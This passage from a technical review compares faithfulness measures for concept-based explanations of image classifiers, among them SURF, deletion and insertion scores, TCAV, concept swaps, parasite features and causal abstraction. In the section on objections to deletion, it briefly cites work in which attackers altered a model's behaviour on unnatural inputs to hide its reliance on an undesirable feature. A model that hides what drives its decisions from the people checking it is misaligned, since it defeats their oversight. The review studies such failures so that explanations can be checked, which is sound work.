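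The paths can reveal a planted cue. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on photographs in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomised the colours. Of the 4,578 images on one path, all but two had a blue patch.

In another experiment, the network sorted photographs of celebrities into five hair categories:

| What the forest receives | Agreement with the network |
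|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final layer | about 90% |

The earlier layers alone predict the answer better than the final layer alone. But they can influence the answer only through the final layer, so this mainly shows how much information is lost by reducing the final layer to five clusters. Using more clusters recovers some of that information, but going from 5 to 10 in the final layer doubles the number of possible paths a reader may have to understand.

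The reader also never sees the forest, which can learn a separate answer for almost any path. An agreement of 90% therefore shows that the paths contain enough information to predict most answers, but not that the network sorts images into these clusters as it computes its answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their method as correlational, not causal.

### Why a powerful surrogate can hide an unfaithful explanation

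Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate stands for the mental calculation a reader does to get from an explanation to a prediction. If that calculation takes a complicated function, the reader still doesn't understand the prediction. They therefore want the surrogate to be as simple as possible and to use every part of the explanation. They also want the score to cover all classes, not just the predicted one.

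Earlier surrogates did not meet these requirements. ICE, which finds concepts by factorising activations much as CRAFT does, came with a surrogate that rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it through the network's own head. ConceptSHAP, another concept-finding method, trains a small network to rebuild the embedding. That network had about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's tests. Neither surrogate uses the importance that the explanation gives each concept.

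The husky classifier shows how a wrong explanation can appear perfectly faithful. Its husky score is 0.1 × ears + 1 × snow − 1.5, and a husky in snow has the embedding (1, 3). An explanation might report these two amounts correctly but give ears an importance of 0.9 and snow 0.1, so readers would think the classifier relied on ears. A surrogate that rebuilds the embedding still recovers (1, 3), and the head returns the correct score of 1.6. Using the stated importances instead gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 − 1.5 = −0.3, which means "beagle" and exposes the error.

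Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), does this calculation for every class:

surrogate score*ₖ* = sum over concepts *j* of (importance of *j* for class *k* × amount of *j* in *z*) + *bₖ*

The formula has no parameters to train, yet it can reproduce a linear head exactly. Any weight vector is its length times a direction, so

*wₖ* · *z* = ‖*wₖ*‖ × (*wₖ*/‖*wₖ*‖ · *z*)

The direction acts as a single concept for class *k*, and the length is its importance.

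SURF reports two errors. The first, SURF-MAE, is the average absolute difference between the network's class scores and the surrogate's, taken over all images and classes. The other, SURF-EMD, converts both sets of class scores into probabilities and computes

½ × sum over classes of |*pₖ* − *p̂ₖ*|

averaged over the images, where *pₖ* is the network's probability for class *k* and *p̂ₖ* is the surrogate's. This is the share of probability that the surrogate puts in the wrong place, from 0 to 1. If the network gives dog, wolf and cat probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the surrogate gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the error is ½ × (0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18) = 0.40, although both answer "dog".

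Kumar and Ahuja measure errors in both class scores and probabilities because each measure has weaknesses. Class scores have no fixed scale, which makes SURF-MAE hard to compare between networks, and its average over 101 classes gives little weight to the predicted one. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but errors among the unlikely classes barely affect them.

### A check with random explanations

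There is no ground truth for how faithful an explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja test the scores on explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they already know. They use a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation consists of the head's own weights. A worse one keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the worst has random directions as well.

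| Surrogate | Explanation | Same top answer | SURF-MAE | SURF-EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| SURF | Random importances | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| SURF | Fully random | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |
| ICE's | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| ICE's | Random importances | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| ICE's | Fully random | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | Perfect | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
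| ConceptSHAP's | Random importances | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| ConceptSHAP's | Fully random | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate cannot detect random importances because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones on two of the three measures. Part of this looks like a training failure, since 9% is a very poor result for a surrogate that has all the information it needs. But better training would not enable it to detect random importances, because it does not use them either.

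With random importances, SURF's surrogate still gave the network's top answer for 97.5% of the images, but its probability error was 0.862. For example, suppose the network scores dog 6, wolf 1 and cat 0, which gives dog a probability of 0.99. If random importances shrink those scores to 0.6, 0.5 and 0, dog still comes first, but its probability drops to 0.41. Agreement on the top answer is therefore a weak test whenever one class is far ahead of the others.

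SURF passes this check, but the check favors it because its surrogate reproduces the perfect explanation by construction. SURF-EMD also barely separates the two random explanations (0.862 and 0.883), although one has every direction right and the other has none. Agreement on the top answer separates them easily, but no single column of the table is enough to judge faithfulness.

### The SURF benchmark

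Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts automatically. They allowed each method five concepts per class on the same ResNet-50. MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a variant that finds concepts in image segments. CDISCO finds its directions with a standard matrix decomposition.

| Method | SURF-MAE | SURF-EMD | Same top answer |
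|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder's explanations misplace about a fifth of the probability. One reason they give is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. To compute all 101 scores, the surrogate must also apply the concepts for "piano" to photographs of crabs, where they fit badly. The sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning 505 features across all classes.

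CRAFT's result may partly reflect a mismatch between the units of its importances and those the surrogate needs. CRAFT measures importance as a share of the variation in the output, which ranks the concepts but was not meant as a weight in a sum. Its top answer is mostly correct but its probability error is large, and random importances give a similar pattern. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the head's weights, which gives the surrogate the units it needs. Multiplying each method's importances by one fitted constant before scoring would show how much of CRAFT's error comes from scale.

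The ranking also depends on the network and the measure. On VGG11, an older classifier, the sparse autoencoder had the best (lowest) SURF-EMD at 0.567, just ahead of ICE at 0.616. But the surrogate built on ICE's concepts gave the network's top answer 93.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the sparse autoencoder's. For a network that estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

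SURF works only at the final layer, because its surrogate relies on the head being linear. The head's weights are already available there, so this is a narrow test of an explanation. SURF does not cover the harder task of explaining how the network produced the embedding. The score also doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so swapping the labels "ears" and "snow" would leave it unchanged.

### Deleting and restoring concepts

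*FACE* is a typical example of scoring by deletion and insertion. Like CRAFT, it factorises activations as *A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ, with the amount of each concept in *U*. To delete a concept, one sets its column in *U* to zero, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the head. With *r* concepts in order of importance, the deletion score is

C-Del = (1/(*r* + 1)) × sum over *k* = 1 to *r* of (accuracy with nothing deleted − accuracy with the top *k* deleted)

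A higher score means that accuracy falls sooner. The insertion score, C-Ins, starts with every concept at zero, restores them in the same order and takes the area under the accuracy curve, so a higher score means a faster recovery. (Some papers report the area under the deletion curve instead, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) does, and then a lower deletion score is better.)

Suppose there are four concepts, and accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% as we remove them one by one. C-Del is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.66. If accuracy rises from 0% to 70%, 90%, 100% and 100% as we add them back, C-Ins is (0.35 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1)/4 = 0.775.

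The factorisation in *FACE* minimises

½‖*A* − *U* *W*ᵀ‖² + *λ* × KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*U* *W*ᵀ))

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals. The KL term, weighted by *λ*, penalises differences between the head's output probabilities for the two. It is included because a small error in the activations can greatly change the head's output. CRAFT's rebuilt activations kept only 40% of the correct answers for photographs of trains. For English springers, CRAFT and ICE kept the right answer but shifted the probabilities considerably.

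On ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion, ahead of CRAFT (0.752) and ICE (0.484). It is less clear whether the KL term explains this lead. The paper reports that a small *λ* of 10⁻⁵ clearly improves the scores, but its appendix gives the same average KL value, 0.302, for *λ* = 10⁻⁵ and *λ* = 10⁻²⁵, where the term can have practically no effect. The starting point of the factorisation made a large difference. For the class "golf", using a structured starting point instead of a random one raised C-Del from 0.39 to 0.92 but C-Ins only from 0.92 to 0.98, so insertion alone would have shown little difference between the two factorisations.

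Deletion scores are also hard to compare between datasets. On a task with four classes of celebrity photographs, FACE's C-Ins was 0.971 but its C-Del only 0.635. The paper suggests that decisions between so few classes rest on fewer features and are less affected by deletion. Another, simpler reason is that with every concept at zero, the head gives the same answer for all images, which is right 25% of the time with four equally common classes. If accuracy fell to 25% at the first deletion and stayed there, C-Del with 25 concepts would be 0.75 × 25/26 = 0.72. With 1,000 classes, it would be about 0.96.

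### Objections to deletion, and replies

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion scores too unreliable to use even for comparison. One of their objections is that setting a concept to zero isn't guaranteed to remove it completely or to leave other concepts unchanged. The choice of replacement value can also change which concept seems more important. Suppose "fur" lies between 4 and 6 in every photograph and averages 5, while "snow" lies between 0 and 3 and averages 1.5. Both have a weight of 1. For a photograph with fur 5 and snow 3, setting each to zero lowers the model's score by 5 for fur and 3 for snow, so fur seems more important. Replacing each with its average lowers the score by 0 for fur and 1.5 for snow, so snow seems more important.

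Their other objection is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with a grey rectangle where the dog's head was, or an embedding with the fur concept removed, may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so accuracy may drop because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which attackers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

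*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews some ways to reduce these problems with deletion. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the features removed, which separates a feature's importance from the effect of an unfamiliar input. However, the retrained model is no longer the one the explanation describes, which is a problem for measuring faithfulness. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content, because the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class.

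An easier remedy is to add a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number of random concepts that also contributed to the prediction. If accuracy drops to 30% in the first case and 35% in the second, most of the drop comes from deleting concepts at all, rather than from which ones were deleted. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a test that can replace deleted concepts with zeros, equal values or the training average, and uses random and reversed deletion orders as controls. The evidence for an explanation is stronger if it scores best with all three replacements than if it does so only with zeros.

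The best reply to the concern about unnatural embeddings is mathematical, but it applies only at the final layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out that a class score there is a weighted sum of the concepts. Deleting a concept therefore lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, regardless of which other concepts are missing and even if the resulting embedding is unnatural. The paper proves that four common ways of ranking concepts, including integrated gradients, all give the best possible deletion and insertion order in this case.

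This answers the objection about unnatural inputs, but not the one about clean deletion, since the fur and snow example also uses a weighted sum. The proof also concerns a single class score, while C-Del uses accuracy, which depends on the competing classes. For example, fur might add 4 to the husky score and 5 to the wolf score, while ears add 2 to husky and nothing to wolf. Fur contributes more to the husky score than ears do, but deleting fur leaves husky ahead by 2 to 0, while deleting ears changes the answer to wolf, by 5 to 4.

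The two families have disagreed in practice as well. HU-MCD's developers claimed, based on a deletion score, that it was more faithful than MCD. Kumar and Ahuja found that this holds only when there are few concepts. As the number of concepts grows, MCD becomes more faithful than HU-MCD, as measured by SURF.

### What the scores take an explanation to claim

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to locate such disagreements. They divide a faithfulness score into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation *e* for an input *x* is

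Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜 of ℓ(*ω*; *s*), over comparisons *ω* drawn from *ν*

Here *s* is no longer a surrogate but the model's score for the output to be explained, such as the class score for "dog". The distribution *ν* supplies comparison inputs *x*′, the rule ℓ judges the model's response using *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x*′), and 𝒜 is usually an average. They call this the faithfulness functional and rewrite eight existing scores in its terms, including these five:

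| Score | Inputs compared with the original | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the selected features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The input with more and more top features disturbed | The score falls | Average |
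| Infidelity | Slightly changed inputs | The score changes by the amount the explanation predicts | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher importance cause larger falls | Correlation |

C-Del adapts the area over the perturbation curve to concepts, using accuracy instead of the class score. MSCD would not qualify as a score in this framework, because such a score must depend on *s*.

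Shanklin and colleagues prove that such scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model uses four features, which could be a dog's tail, nose, ears and collar:

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| Nose and ears | 7 |
| Ears and collar | 6 |
| Tail and collar | 5 |
| Tail and nose | 1 |

Explanation A selects the nose and ears, and explanation B selects the ears and collar. Keeping only A's features lowers the model's output by 20 − 7 = 13 points, and keeping only B's lowers it by 20 − 6 = 14. A smaller drop is better for sufficiency, so A scores better on that measure. Removing A's features leaves the tail and collar and lowers the output by 20 − 5 = 15, while removing B's leaves the tail and nose and lowers it by 20 − 1 = 19. A larger drop is better for comprehensiveness, so B scores better on that measure.

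Another explanation, C, assigns 12 to the tail, 3 to the nose, 2 to the ears and 1 to the collar. Each number is the points lost when only that feature is missing, so C has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score. The corresponding numbers behind A and B have infidelities of 25.5 and 28. But C's top two features, the tail and nose, do worst on both of the other scores, with 19 for sufficiency and 14 for comprehensiveness.

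The conflict arises because the features interact. The tail matters a lot when all the other features are present, but very little when only the nose is. If each feature added a fixed number of points and an empty input scored zero, the losses for sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always add up to the full score, so the two could never disagree. A single class score at a linear head is additive in this way if deleting a concept means setting it to zero. Probabilities and accuracies are not additive, which may be why insertion and deletion disagreed for the "golf" class.

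Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between scores is not measurement error. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it. Which of these matters for a given explanation depends only on its intended use.

Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting just the short history or just the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice is a defensible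 way to divide responsibility, though it is less useful to someone checking for errors or trying to qualify.

This account fits the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well. It fits deletion with zeros less well, because the same claim about a concept can pass or fail depending on how one removes the concept. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether a choice like this is part of the claim or part of the measurement.

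### Scores that vary by concept

A single score for an explanation can also hide large differences between its concepts. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested the concepts of lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) on 40 photographs of the retina from four datasets. One system, MedSAM, outlined each structure in the image, and another, a vision-language model, answered questions about it. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 combinations of them. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how strongly a blackout affected the regions relevant to a concept and how much the system's response for that concept changed.

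| System | Lesions | Blood vessels | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Vision-language model | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

The ranges cover the four datasets. Blood vessels were the vision-language model's most faithful concept on every dataset, but not MedSAM's on any of them. The coarse regions may explain part of this. Vessels run across the whole retina, so blacking out nearly any region removes some of them, while the optic disc may lie within a single region.

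Other measures in the same study did not always agree with faithfulness. Mollapour and colleagues weight the altered images by their similarity to the original, and tried two ways of measuring that similarity. For the vision-language model's blood vessels on one dataset, switching between them hardly affected faithfulness (0.60 and 0.59), but the accuracy with which the explanation located the vessels dropped from 0.55 to 0.05. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc were very stable when a date was added to the image, with an overlap of at least 0.96 out of 1, even on a dataset where their faithfulness was only 0.31.

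The study also illustrates Kumar and Ahuja's worry about surrogates. Mollapour and colleagues replaced a linear surrogate with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict the responses from which regions were blacked out. For MedSAM, this raised the share of variation explained from 0.65 to 0.85. The better fit suggests that the regions interact, but the new surrogate is much harder to follow. Neither system made a diagnosis in this study, so the scores measure whether a concept's response follows the image, not whether a decision uses the concept.

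### From a list of features to a tree

The faithfulness functional applies to explanations that select or weight an input's features. An attribute tree both selects and arranges attributes, and applying the functional to it would require several extra decisions.

We have to decide what an LVX tree means before we can choose a score for its faithfulness. If LVX returns "bushy", "tail" and "nose" for a photograph of a dog, this could mean that the network's answer depends on these attributes, which calls for a score like comprehensiveness, or that they are enough for the answer, which calls for sufficiency. It could also mean only that the embedding lies near pictures of these things, in which case a test based on the class score would be the wrong one.

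Next, one needs a way to remove an attribute. A bushy tail is harder to remove than a word in a text because it is not a separate part of the input. One could edit it out of the photograph or change the embedding. LVX represents a node by a set of points, which gives no direction to subtract, so changing the embedding would require fitting a direction, for example with Kim and colleagues' concept vectors. Whatever replaces the tail should come from images chosen independently of the tree, so that the test does not depend on the explanation it evaluates.

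The hierarchy then limits which removals make sense. A dog without a tail cannot have a bushy tail, so removing "tail" must also remove "bushy" and "curled". In a tree with those three nodes and "nose", only 10 of the 16 possible combinations of present and absent nodes follow this rule. A score that removes random sets of features, such as faithfulness correlation, would have to sample only from these 10.

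Importance also needs a new definition, because removing a parent concept also removes its children. Suppose the dog score is 10, and it falls to 8 without the bushiness and to 5 without the tail. If "bushy" gets an importance of 2 and "tail" gets 5, they add up to 7, but removing both lowers the score by only 5. One solution is to give "tail" only the 3 points that "bushy" does not account for.

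Even then, the score, like MSCD, would not test the links between nodes. One could test a link directly by replacing the bushy tail with a curled one and, separately, removing the tail. If the network's score falls by 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, the network responds to tails in general as well as to bushiness, as the link implies. If it falls by 5 in both cases, the "tail" node adds nothing to the explanation.

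Finally, the functional scores one input, while a class tree describes all members of a class, so one also has to combine the scores over images. An average can hide a systematic failure. If a tree for "husky" passes on all 95 photographs taken in snow and fails on all 5 taken on grass, its average is 95%, but its score for the worst group is zero.

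## Can interventions show that the network uses the concepts in the tree?

Interventions can show that a class score depends on a particular direction in the embedding space. This dependence shows that the network uses the concept named on a node only if the direction represents that concept, and a badly chosen direction can pass quite demanding tests.

The head may not use a concept even if we can read it from the embedding. The retrained husky classifier still represents snow, but its score is 3 × ears + 0 × snow − 1.5, so snow does not affect the decision.

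Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a similar case, in which a copy of a language model has one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, would not count the neuron as representing gender. For part of a system to represent a property, they require that the part carry information about the property, that the system use this information in its task, and that the part be capable of getting the property wrong. The extra neuron fails the second requirement.

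### Small steps along a concept

The simplest test of use is to move an embedding slightly along a concept's direction and see how fast the class score changes. Kim and colleagues introduced this test in 2017 under the name TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". For an embedding *z*, a concept vector *v* of length 1 and a class score *hₖ*, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

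sensitivity = limit of (*hₖ*(*z* + *εv*) − *hₖ*(*z*))/*ε* as *ε* shrinks to 0 = ∇*hₖ*(*z*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

The original husky head has weights of 0.1 for ears and 1 for snow, so a step along the true ears direction (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 0.1. But an "ears" vector fitted mostly to photographs of huskies in snow might be (0.6, 0.8). A step along that vector gives a sensitivity of 0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.86, which would be attributed to ears even though it comes mostly from snow.

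At earlier layers, the sensitivity can differ from image to image. Suppose the husky score there is ears × snow. The sensitivity to ears then equals the amount of snow, which is 3 for a husky in snow and 0 for a husky on grass. If 95 of 100 huskies stand in snow, the TCAV score for ears is 0.95.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could separately estimate how much each concept mattered. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. The word always matched the object in one training set and was wrong at different rates in the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without words to see whether each relied on the word or the object. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, reliance on the object grew as the words became less accurate,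 and the TCAV score rose with it. When 50 people looked at heatmaps of important pixels instead, they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence for TCAV, although a printed word is much easier to separate from an object than a part of the object is, such as a dog's tail.

#### Choosing words by their influence

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, published in May 2026 by the researchers behind TEXTER, uses the derivative to choose the phrases in an explanation. Its method, FaithTrace, uses the same kind of linear map into CLIP's embedding space as TEXTER. For each of 130 candidate phrases, it finds the direction *vₜ* in the classifier's space that most quickly increases the mapped embedding's similarity to the phrase. The phrase's influence is ∇*hₖ*(*z*) · *vₜ*, and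 the phrases with the most influence become the explanation.

Like TEXTER, FaithTrace can distinguish the two husky classifiers. If "snowy ground" corresponds to (0, 1) and "pointed ears" to (1, 0), retraining the head changes the influence of "snowy ground" from 1 to 0 and that of "pointed ears" from 0.1 to 3.

The researchers tested FaithTrace on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative influence, meaning that a step towards it lowered the score of the predicted class:

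| How the phrase was chosen | ResNet-50 | ViT | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the list | 85.5% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept | 39.0% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 25.4% | 27.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace was almost certain to do best in this comparison, because it selects phrases by the same score used to evaluate them. The results for the other methods are more informative, because they show that phrases matching an image, or a picture of its important features, often point in a direction that counts against the prediction.

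Most of the random phrases lower the predicted class's score, even though a language model and a vision-language model wrote them for that class. This raises a doubt about the directions themselves. It may happen because CLIP places images and text in separate regions, so every phrase's direction may include the same step from images towards text, whatever the phrase means.

The researchers also took larger steps, of 1% to 32% of the embedding's length, and measured the classifier's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. On DINO ViT-S/8, steps towards random phrases lowered confidence by a total of 0.07 over the six step sizes, and steps away from them lowered it by 0.13. Moving the embedding in almost any direction therefore seems to lower confidence, so a fall after moving away from a concept is weak evidence on its own that the network uses that concept. For FaithTrace's phrases, steps towards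 the phrase raised confidence by 0.11 and steps away lowered it by 0.40, as one would expect if the concept supports the prediction.

In one example, a classifier misclassified a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", while the other methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so FaithTrace's explanation is believable. Replacing the background in the jay photograph would test it without relying on CLIP.

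### Removing and adding a concept

A derivative can miss a concept that matters. Suppose the husky score at an earlier layer is 3 × ears until ears reaches 0.5, then stays at 1.5. For a husky with ears at 1, a small step doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is zero. But setting ears to 0 lowers the score by 1.5.

To remove a concept with direction *v*, one subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along it. To add *a* units of the concept, one moves the embedding along *v* by that amount:

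removal: *z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *v*)*v*

addition: *z*′ = *z* + *av*

Removing snow from a husky at (1, 3) gives (1, 0), which lowers the original classifier's score from 1.6 to −1.4 and leaves the retrained classifier's score at 1.5. But removal also depends on having the right direction. With the mixed "ears" vector (0.6, 0.8), *z* · *v* is 3, and removal gives (1 − 1.8, 3 − 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6). The original classifier's score falls to −0.98, so ears seem decisive, although most of the drop comes from the reduction in snow. The new embedding also has a negative amount of ears, which no photograph produces.

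Another difficulty is that the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the network writes it. Suppose a tail adds (1, 1) to an embedding and grass adds (0, 1). The first number alone gives the amount of tail, so the reading direction is (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) would remove only half of the tail's contribution. Removing all of it requires subtracting the writing direction, (1, 1).

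In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) learned both directions for each concept. They studied a network that tells real faces from deepfakes, images in which software has replaced or altered a face. They extracted 16 concepts from one of the network's late layers and gave them names such as "real-nose" and "fake-mouth", based on where in the face they appeared and how they affected the output.

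Vanian and colleagues then tried to correct the detector's mistakes. If it had labelled a fake face real, they strengthened concepts that favour "fake" and weakened those that favour "real". This corrected 99.8% of the misclassified images, which shows that the concepts can control the output, but not that they caused the mistakes. They changed only concepts with a sensitivity above 0.9 in either direction, so large enough changes should flip nearly any answer. A useful control would make equally large changes along other directions to which the detector is sensitive.

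A detector can also be sensitive to a concept that it rarely uses. One of the 16 concepts had a sensitivity of 0.98 towards "real" but was active in 0.0% of the images. The detector would respond to this concept if it appeared, but the concept can explain hardly any actual predictions.

### Swapping a concept between two inputs

A swap replaces the amount of a concept in one embedding with the amount from another. This avoids having to choose an artificial value such as zero. If the receiver is the input to change and the donor is the input that supplies the concept, the new embedding is

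*z*′ = *z*(receiver) + (*z*(donor) · *v* − *z*(receiver) · *v*)*v*

In one example, the receiver is a husky on grass at (1, 0) and the donor is a beagle in snow at (0, 3). Swapping in the donor's snow value along (0, 1) moves the receiver to (1, 3). The original classifier's husky score rises from −1.4 to 1.6, while the retrained classifier's score stays at 1.5, so only the original classifier uses snow.

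Vanian and colleagues swapped all 16 concepts at once, which they call concept cloning. They split each embedding into a base, in which every concept sits exactly at the threshold between present and absent, and the amounts by which the concepts depart from it:

*z*′ = base(receiver) + sum over concepts of (donor's amount × writing direction)

If the concepts drive the decision, the detector should now give the donor's answer. It did so 87.34% of the time.

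The strength of this result depends on how the pairs were chosen. About 78% of the test images are fake. If the pairs were random and the detector's answers had the same balance, the receiver and donor would agree about 66% of the time without any swap (0.78² + 0.22²). A detector that always answered "fake" after the swap would match the donor 78% of the time. The result is higher than both figures, but it would be much easier to interpret with a balanced set of pairs.

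The swap also tests the 16 concepts only as a group. Testing "fake-mouth" would require swapping that concept alone. About 25 dimensions account for over 90% of the variation in this layer, so 16 directions may carry most of what distinguishes one face from another, regardless of which concepts they are named after. Swapping 16 random directions from the same 25 dimensions would show how much the choice of concepts matters.

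### When a swap misleads

Even a swap of a single concept can suggest that a network uses something it ignores. The retrained husky classifier ignores snow, so it gives a beagle on grass at (0, 0) and a beagle in snow at (0, 3) the same score of −1.5. Suppose someone looks for "snow" along the diagonal *v* = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between ears and snow. The two photographs differ along this diagonal, so it appears to carry information about snow. Swapping the snowy beagle's value into the other one gives

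(0, 0) + 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1.5, 1.5)

The husky score rises from −1.5 to 3, and the classifier labels the beagle a husky. The score rises because the swap turns part of the difference in snow into a change in ears, which the head uses. Swapping along the true snow direction would not have changed the score.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and found examples in real language models. They trained a linear map to find a direction in Pythia-1b, a small language model, along which the gender of a sentence's subject would control whether the next verb was "is" or "are". English has no such rule and the model does not follow one, but the search still found directions along which swapping a feminine subject for a masculine one strongly affected the verb.

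Another example is harder to dismiss because it uses a plausible concept, carrying in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that seems to encode this carry. When they replaced the value along it with the value from a sum without a carry, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81, as it should. But removing the two dimensions they had found with their map lowered the model's accuracy on sums like 27 + 64 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

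Plotting the embeddings can also expose a parasite feature. In both examples, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. By contrast, for the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the embeddings of ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produces the right verb.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount that Makelov and colleagues called swaps unfaithful if they exploit directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a real concept may lie partly along such a direction, so using one does not prove that the result is an illusion. Wu and colleagues' reply seems right, but it is also a reason not to rely on a successful swap alone.

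### Causal abstraction

An explanation that connects several concepts makes more predictions than a list does. It implies what should happen to the rest of the computation when any one of the concepts changes. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for testing this. It treats the explanation as a small algorithm and requires interventions on the algorithm and on the network to give matching results:

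translation of (network's result after an intervention) = algorithm's result after the corresponding intervention

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task involving two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair in turn, then compares the two results. Suppose both of the receiver's pairs match, but the donor's first pair doesn't. Copying the result for the first pair from donor to receiver should change the algorithm's answer from "yes" to "no". Copying the corresponding part of the network's internal state should change the network's answer in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

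In a network trained on this task, no group of neurons corresponded to "the first pair matches". Researchers found a counterpart only after rotating the space of a hidden layer. The standard therefore requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually train this map to make the swaps agree as often as possible.

The standard can reveal a difference that a comparison of outputs largely misses, as the husky classifiers show. The rule "husky if the ears are pointed" fits nearly all the training photographs under either head. We can test the rule further by swapping ears among the four embeddings (1, 3), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), which gives 16 pairings of receiver and donor. Under the rule, the answer should always follow the donor's ears. The retrained classifier's answer does so on all 16 swaps. The original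 classifier's answer follows the receiver's snow, so it matches the rule on only 8, which is no better than chance.

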